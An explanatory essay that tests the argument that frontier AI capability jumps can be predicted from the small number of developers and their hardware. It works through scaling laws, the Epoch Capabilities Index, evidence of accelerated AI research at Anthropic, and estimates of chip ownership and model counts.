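# Does the small number of companies finishing frontier AI training runs make the next capability jump predictable?

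## The argument and the terms it uses

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system with abilities at or near the best of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce these models in training runs, each a continuous job in which a large set of chips fits a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to data. A frontier run is one that produces a frontier model. The largest runs need data centers that cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so few companies can attempt them. Some forecasters conclude that anyone who watches those companies and their hardware can predict the next jump in AI capability.

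### From first experiment to public release

Work on a model starts long before its main run. Members of the team behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, later discussed the project on video. According to the notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the team began about two years before the release, knowing that a big new cluster of chips was coming, and prepared for roughly a year before the run began. It spent much of that year on smaller experiments and "de-risking" runs. The team introduced its planned changes one after another and checked that the gain from each persisted as the models grew.

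The next stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The chips then adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. The GPT-4.5 team launched its run with unresolved problems, as it says it almost always does. New hardware failed often in the early weeks, and one bug with many seemingly unrelated symptoms came from a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a team member on the expected finishing date, which kept shifting "from, let's say, two years to something tangible".

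In the reinforcement learning stage, the company rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Training methods vary from model to model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of answers. OpenAI then ran safety evaluations and reported no significant increase in risk over its existing models.

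A company can use a finished model internally for months before the public hears of it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out three unreleased models on charts Anthropic published in December 2026. The models date from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time.

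Releasing a model to the public is as much a commercial decision as a technical one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" at 15 to 30 times the price of the older GPT-4o, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not yet decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers long term.

### Compute, loss and ability

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10^25 FLOP.

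Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For a text of N tokens, the usual formula is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log p(token, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is the same number with the logarithm undone. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and, with natural logarithms, a loss of about 1.39. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the measure as central because prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression. In his view, most of what looks like a diverse set of AI techniques harnesses the intelligence that comes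 from training a better compressor.

If the unseen text used for testing resembles the training data, a model that merely memorizes well will look clever. OpenAI therefore tests on its internal codebase, which is not on the internet. In Lockwood's excerpts, the GPT-4.5 team calls this code the best unseen text it has.

Loss does not measure the effect of the reinforcement learning stage, and users care about how well a model performs tasks. A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It gives each model a capability number, much like a chess player's Elo rating, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, from chance when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty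 to nearly 100 percent when it is far above. The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research group Epoch AI. In November 2025, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range from roughly 152 to 158.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to an Anthropic text that 53AI reposted, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

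### The five premises

With these terms, the argument goes as follows:

1. Few companies finish a frontier run in any one year.
2. Their hardware shows when those runs will happen and how large they will be.
3. Training compute fixes the pretraining loss. The link is a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size and data, and so of compute.
4. The pretraining loss fixes what the model can do.
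5. Because the companies are few, a forecaster can follow each of them.

The conclusion is that the next capability jump, a gain clearly larger than the existing trend would give over the same interval, is predictable.

Suppose a company is building a data center with ten times the chips of its last one. A forecaster estimates the opening date from the construction work and calculates how many FLOP the chips could perform in a training run of a few months. The forecaster then uses the scaling law to predict the model's loss from that number, and looks at earlier models to estimate roughly what a model with that loss could do. The forecaster repeats this for every company on a short list and looks for the first big drop in predicted loss.

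Predicting a jump requires knowing something about its causes, so the argument has to cover hardware and loss. A much simpler way to forecast AI is to draw a line through past index scores and extend it. Ho and colleagues do this and call the result a naive forecast. This method cannot predict a jump, because a jump is by definition a departure from the line.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. A forecaster who gave each premise an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give all five about a 33 percent chance of holding. The premises are not really independent, though, because one change could weaken several of them. If strong models stopped needing enormous clusters, more companies could build such models, the clusters would reveal less, and following every developer would become harder.

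### Caputo's version, and his doubts

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) discusses a similar scenario as a concern and clearly states the thinking behind the premises. Nicholas Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that laws on frontier AI assumed larger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities. While that held, he argued, the field was relatively transparent, predictable and centralized. Scaling took scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see who was doing it by tracking those resources. Scaling laws "roughly" predicted what a run would produce. Only large companies could pay for the runs, so regulators had a short list to watch. The European Union's AI Act relies on the same assumption when it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

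Even in this favourable account, the inference from loss to ability is the weak step. Caputo wrote that loss correlates "reasonably well" with useful skills, and that models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted from the way they were trained. That may be good enough for a regulator who needs to know which companies to call, but the fourth premise requires a much stronger link between loss and ability.

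Caputo's larger doubt was whether the arrangement would last. According to reports at the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs, and some leading researchers blamed a shortage of good data. He cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, compared with the 15 trillion or so that leading models seemed to use, but noted that companies were apparently already running into trouble. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were improving by a different route.

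Caputo then described how the industry might become less concentrated. If pretraining hit a ceiling, the leaders would stop buying up so many of the best chips, and the price of reaching the ceiling would fall. Followers would catch up, and some researchers would leave to found rivals. Regulators would then face more companies, trying more varied methods with less certain results. Caputo did not claim that this had to happen. Chips for running models might become the new bottleneck, or companies might automate research so thoroughly that breakthroughs came in proportion to compute. In either case, a company's size would matter again.

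OpenAI's figures from November 2026 support part of the diagnosis. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, which is how GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5. Anyone who assumed that each new model needs a larger training run would have overestimated the compute used for GPT-5.

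But thezvi sees pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onward, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2. So Caputo was right that the link between pretraining scale and ability could weaken, but too quick to suspect that pretraining itself was finished. He did allow that it might not be.

### What a forecast is about, and who makes it

"Predictable" can mean four things here. A forecaster might predict only that a jump is coming. They might predict its date, in which case they need to specify whether they mean the end of the training run, the first internal use or the public release, since these can be months apart. They might predict its size, measured on an index or in hours of work. Or they might predict which new abilities the model will have, such as finding flaws in software or proving theorems, which is often all that matters to someone preparing for a particular danger.

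Predictability also depends on what the forecaster can see. A forecaster inside the company sees the results of the small experiments, the plan for the cluster and the loss curve as the run proceeds, while one outside sees buildings, chip purchases, the test scores of released models and whatever the company chooses to publish. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside these companies, and proposes publishing several measures, including how a company divides up its compute.

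Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's staff could see this with each new model, while everyone else got the numbers on November 22, 2026.

In the second disclosure, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate how much compute its models need, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as 机器之心 reported. That total includes the reinforcement learning stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more. Outsiders were therefore wrong about the compute used for many models already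 on sale, which is easier to estimate than the compute for a run that has not started.

Some people have only part of an insider's information. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report and shared a draft of an internal review. The risk report drew heavily on evidence that the public does not have, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Insiders at one company are also outsiders at the others, so nobody has inside information about every company on the short list. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, which implies that competitors did not already have that picture.

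OpenAI's researchers correctly expected that a training run about ten times larger would give them the next model in the series, GPT-4.5, but they didn't foresee all of its abilities. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was the point at "that next order of magnitude". The team also regards test loss as predictable. But the model had nuanced skills that, in one team member's words in the Deciphr AI notes, "were not in anyone's bingo card". Even so, tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that OpenAI's launch video showed it behind o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. The paper released with GPT-4.5 described it as "not a frontier model", but Fortune noticed that OpenAI deleted the line a few hours later.

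## What counts as a capability jump

To count as a capability jump, a model has to score clearly above the trend of the best models before it. GPT-4.5 came from a bigger training run and had skills its developers didn't expect, but those are not enough to make it a jump. Epoch AI puts it at about 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points below o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

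### Measuring a jump in months

The most useful unit for the gap is time:

size of the jump = (the model's score − the score the trend gives for that date) ÷ the trend's slope

If the slope is in points per year, the result is how many years earlier the model reached its score than the trend would have. AI Impacts, a research group, used a similar measure in its studies of discontinuous progress in the history of technology, expressing each leap as a number of years of progress at the previous rate.

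Anthropic's recent models have gained about 29 points a year on AECI, the company's own version of the index. At that rate, a gap of 1.65 points is about three weeks of progress (1.65 ÷ 29 = 0.057 years), and a gap of 10 points is about four months. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) did the three-week calculation for two unreleased Anthropic models, each of which had the same date as a public model and differed from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay took each pair to be different saved versions of one pretrained model.

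Whether a gain counts as a jump depends heavily on the slope used for comparison. Ten points is almost eight months of progress at 15.5 points a year, and more than fourteen months at 8.3. A forecaster who keeps using an old, shallow trend will often count normal progress on a newer, steeper trend as a jump.

Whether a release counts as a jump also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5 scored 150, about 13 points above GPT-4.5, which had come out a little over five months earlier. At the trend rate of 15.5 points a year, that gain would take ten months, so GPT-5 looks nearly five months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had released o3-pro in June 2025 with a score of almost 149. GPT-5 beat that by little more than a point two months later, when the trend predicted a gain of about two and a half. People who went straight from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 saw a large improvement, but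 most of it was already available in o3-pro.

Even a correct calculation depends on the accuracy of the scores. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is almost seven points wide, which is over five months of progress at 15.5 points a year. One model's score isn't enough to reliably detect a jump much smaller than that range.

Measuring in time also avoids an illusion caused by the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability numbers with METR's time horizons and found that a steady yearly gain in capability multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year. On a chart marked in hours, each year's gain therefore looks much larger than the one before, even when progress stays on trend. The number of months by which a model arrives early is the same on either scale.

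### Steps, slopes and releases

After a jump, progress continues at its old pace from a higher level. In an acceleration, the pace increases, so the gap above the old trend keeps growing. A release effect is steady progress that looks sudden to the public because a company releases models only occasionally.

Jumps and accelerations look alike at first and can be told apart only by the scores of later models. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a new model scores five points above that trend. If the cause is a jump, models a year later will still be five points above the old trend. If the pace has doubled to 30 points a year, the gap reaches five points four months after the change and 15 points after a year. Someone who mistakes the acceleration for a jump will therefore underestimate scores at the one-year mark by ten points.

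A release effect can occur even when progress is steady. If a company improves by 29 points a year and releases a model every three months, the public will see gains of about seven points at a time. If the company holds back a release so that six months pass between models, the public will see a gain of more than 14 points. Dating each model by when the company finished it, instead of when the public got it, removes the effect, but outsiders seldom know the finish date.

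Anthropic's December 2026 figures for once allow an unreleased model to be compared with both the best public model and the trend. Kaplan mentioned an unreleased model with an AECI of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compares this with the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. The 6.9-point difference is about three months of progress at 29 points a year. Aaron Staley replied on the same page that the new model was on trend, because a model that kept up the pace between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have reached 185 by mid-November. By that reckoning, the new model is only 1.3 points, or about two weeks, ahead of the trend, and most of the gain users would notice on its release would be a release effect.

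### How the index works, and the break in 2024

The method behind the index can compare models that never took the same tests. Ho and colleagues predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is its slope and σ is the S-shaped curve, which runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them and the slopes until the predictions come as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores to fit.

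An old model and a new one that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale, because models from the years between them will have been tested on some of the benchmarks used for each, and all the scores are fitted together. The team therefore left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. The team therefore had to choose both, using the WinoGrande benchmark as the reference. Dividing a gap by a yearly slope cancels out the unit, which is another reason to state jumps in months.

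Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, as did Google's Gemini models on GeoBench, which involves images. A model could make a large jump in one skill with little change in its capability number.

Epoch AI used the index to look for a change of pace between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysis used only the 17 models, out of 149 in the data, that set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that met at each of 5,000 possible dates, and April 8, 2024 gave the smallest errors. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration of roughly 90 percent.

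The evidence for a bend is fairly strong, but its date and size are uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra complexity. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the estimated date from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024.

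This analysis could not have found a jump, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later models left out of the fit. It also checked that more frequent releases did not explain the result. On three of the measures, the best description was one line for ordinary models and a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. So the break in 2024 was probably both a jump and an acceleration.

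The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed neither. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. Or companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. The three measures that did speed up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

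### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The best evidence of a more recent change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

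The estimate varies considerably with the method. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

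METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not take part in the assessment, works through a large consequence of the finding about compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If compute and methods each used to supply half of the growth, and total growth then doubles while compute keeps its old pace, the contribution from methods has to triple. Cotra estimates that it grew 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, a change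 that even a perfect count of Anthropic's chips would not have shown.

### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger family than its Opus models, arrived in the middle of this period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the Substack Forecasting AI Futures, describes the gain from Claude Mythos Preview. If the title's figures are right, the model was at least six months early. The post extrapolates from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours to estimate 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's own measurement could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

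A gain that large could make the year's average steep without lastingly changing the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one can argue for a single step at Mythos with the same slope before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models on METR's chart rule that out because their results keep rising too quickly after the step. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

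dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and favours a combination: a substantial jump with Mythos, then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow researchers time to make use of the new model, gives 1.69. The combination leaves room for a bigger training run to have caused the step while better methods caused the change in slope. dprkay thinks METR's statement about compute may apply only to the slope. If it also applies to the step, then Opus 4.7, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview, must have used far less compute than the trend would suggest.

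The individual trend lines in dprkay's charts can't all continue. The smaller Opus models have been gaining almost 35 points a year and the larger Mythos models 27 to 29, so if both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos outputs. The error bars are also wide enough that dprkay doesn't rule out that the pattern is noise.

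A change in slope could also have an older cause. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), split the index by company and found that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, so the industry was not moving at four times its original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

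This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since an industry that had already sped up would have less left to gain. It does not explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, because reinforcement learning does not affect that loss. A single step with no change of slope is the weakest explanation of Anthropic's scores. It is still unclear whether the slope only became steeper or there was also a step, and what the cause was.

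The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. A one-time step would not meet the first condition, and nostalgebraist's explanation would weaken the case for the second. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" it.

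A jump would be easier to foresee if it came from compute alone. Suppose a company's pace had not changed, but one model scored well above trend because the company had trained it on far more chips than usual. A forecaster who had watched the company install those chips might have expected the gain, as the five premises require. If better methods had caused the same gain, the forecaster could not have predicted it from the chips.

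### When the tests become too easy

All of these estimates need tests that can distinguish between strong models. The index's S-shaped curve shows why a benchmark gets worse at this as scores approach 100 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain of one unit of capability raises a model's score from 50 to 73 percent if the benchmark's difficulty matches the model's starting capability. The same gain raises a score of 95 percent to only 98, a difference small enough that a few mistakes in the answer key can hide it.

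Harder benchmarks only partly solve the problem. Ho and colleagues found that the newest ones had few high scores, so the fit probably overestimates their difficulty, and those estimates are the least certain. METR noted that scores on the benchmarks used in AECI are also nearing the maximum.

METR's software tasks were close to this limit by March 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress, so a jump equal to six months of progress could go undetected.

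Converting index scores into time horizons does not solve the problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with OpenAI's and Google's reports on AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR published an update to its tests on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks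 that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its employees considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A large gain could still show up on tasks like these, but someone has to judge the work.

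## How few companies finish frontier runs

The argument's first premise is that few companies finish a frontier run in any one year. "Few" could refer to the companies with most of the chips, the largest runs or the most capable models. These groups differed in 2025 and 2026, though forecasters often treat them as one. The premise holds much better for model capability than for chip ownership.

### Who has the chips

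Chip capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

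According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had over 1 million, and xAI had 0.6 to 0.7 million. The world had about 16 million in operation if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The three companies therefore had 20 to 30 percent of the total. Google and Meta owned about another third, but their frontier AI labs probably used only half of that. Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

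Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with a range for each developer. It lists xAI as SpaceXAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
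| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the total if the total is 16 million, but 51 percent if it is 12 million. The share is therefore probably under half, but that depends on how quickly data centers install their chips.

OpenAI's figure has the best support because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from this power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the method assumes that each year's new power went to the mix of chips Nvidia had recently been selling. It then divides the power by what each type of chip draws,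 including its share of the server. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of two and a half H100s, so the estimate rises if OpenAI got its newer chips early. Across the whole fleet, this works out to roughly one H100-equivalent per 1,100 watts. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the figure from power.

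The evidence on the other developers is more mixed. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That figure is a competitor's guess, and it is hard to reconcile with reported spending, because Anthropic would have had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power for 42 percent of the money. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. A total above a million H100-equivalents is still plausible, since one Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000. Outsiders have a fair idea of how much compute Google and Meta own, but not of how much their AI labs get. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, for example. These estimates don't include Chinese developers.

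Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Even xAI has rented a whole data center to Anthropic. A company can therefore attempt a frontier run without owning any chips if it can afford to rent them.

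A very large run needs only a small part of the world's supply. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If a company runs 100,000 of them for three months (about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) and gets 30 percent of that speed, the total is

100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to the public estimates for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, which are among the largest for any model of 2025. It would have occupied about a sixth of SpaceXAI's chips. The roughly ten million H100-equivalents outside the five developers would be enough for a hundred such clusters, though they are spread over many owners, who use them for recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and much else. But a worldwide shortage of chips can't be the whole reason so few companies attempt runs of this size. Cost, expertise and the prospect of earning the money back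 must matter too.

### How quickly the leaders could take over the supply

Chips may soon become far more concentrated. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that together use 20 percent of the world's compute. They quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, so their share grows by a third annually:

share after t years = 20 percent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

After two and a half years the share has doubled to about 41 percent. After five years the formula gives 84 percent, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80.

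The growth rates from late 2026 leave this picture almost unchanged. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in world compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute grows in line with spending, the midpoint for the two companies is 3.5 times a year. That is about 35 percent higher than the world rate, close to the 33 percent Epoch AI assumed in its illustration.

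Small changes in these rates greatly change the timeline, though. If both leaders grew at Anthropic's rate, they would go from 20 to 80 percent in a little over three years. At OpenAI's rate, it would take almost ten. Spending is also an imperfect guide to capacity, since chips become more cost-effective each year, while rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026.

Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require investment in AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If two companies used most of the supply, the first premise would be at its strongest, but the rapid growth in compute behind many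 forecasts would probably be over.

### How many runs count as large

The number of large runs depends on how "large" is defined. An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. More and more models cross such a threshold as chips improve and budgets grow, and the European Commission is now reviewing the Act's threshold. A relative threshold depends on the size of other runs. It might include every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Epoch AI's database also uses a relative definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

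Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast model counts under both kinds of threshold. They assumed that total AI compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year, with 40 percent going to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training compute among runs of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90 percent went to models within one order of magnitude of the largest. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a median and a 90 percent range for each year.

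| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, new each year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |

Under the same forecast, a regulator using the 10^25 line would have between 103 and 306 models to deal with by the end of 2028, but a median of only around seven new runs a year would be within a factor of about three of the largest.

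The forecast number holds steady at seven largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning assumed that in each year from 2025 to 2028 the largest run would take between 5 and 50 percent of that year's training compute. If the largest run takes 20 percent, there is room for at most five runs of that size, however much the total grows. The forecast is therefore not independent evidence that the number of models near the frontier will stay small. There is some evidence from past years, since between three and five models a year fell within half an order of magnitude of the largest from 2020 to 2023. The number within a full order of magnitude varied more, from 7 to 19 a year.

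Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later and based on the same database, forecasts that about 10 models will pass 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The figure for the start of 2027 ranges from about 10, if investment levels off and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, to about 80, if investment grows rapidly and is spread across many developers. The median is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 for almost the same date.

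The two forecasts differ more about the top of the field. Epoch AI expects the number of models trained with over a tenth of the largest run's compute to grow slowly to 11 a year in 2030, while Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 a year well before then. Epoch AI's scenarios range from 3 to 56, and it calls the historical trend weak. Growth in the group of companies at the top is therefore much less certain than growth in the number of models above a fixed compute threshold.

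### What the actual count shows

Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, plus 22 more that might have reached that level. That fits Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 by the end of the year. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. Only two of the 12 had a model estimated above 10^26 FLOP: xAI, with Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

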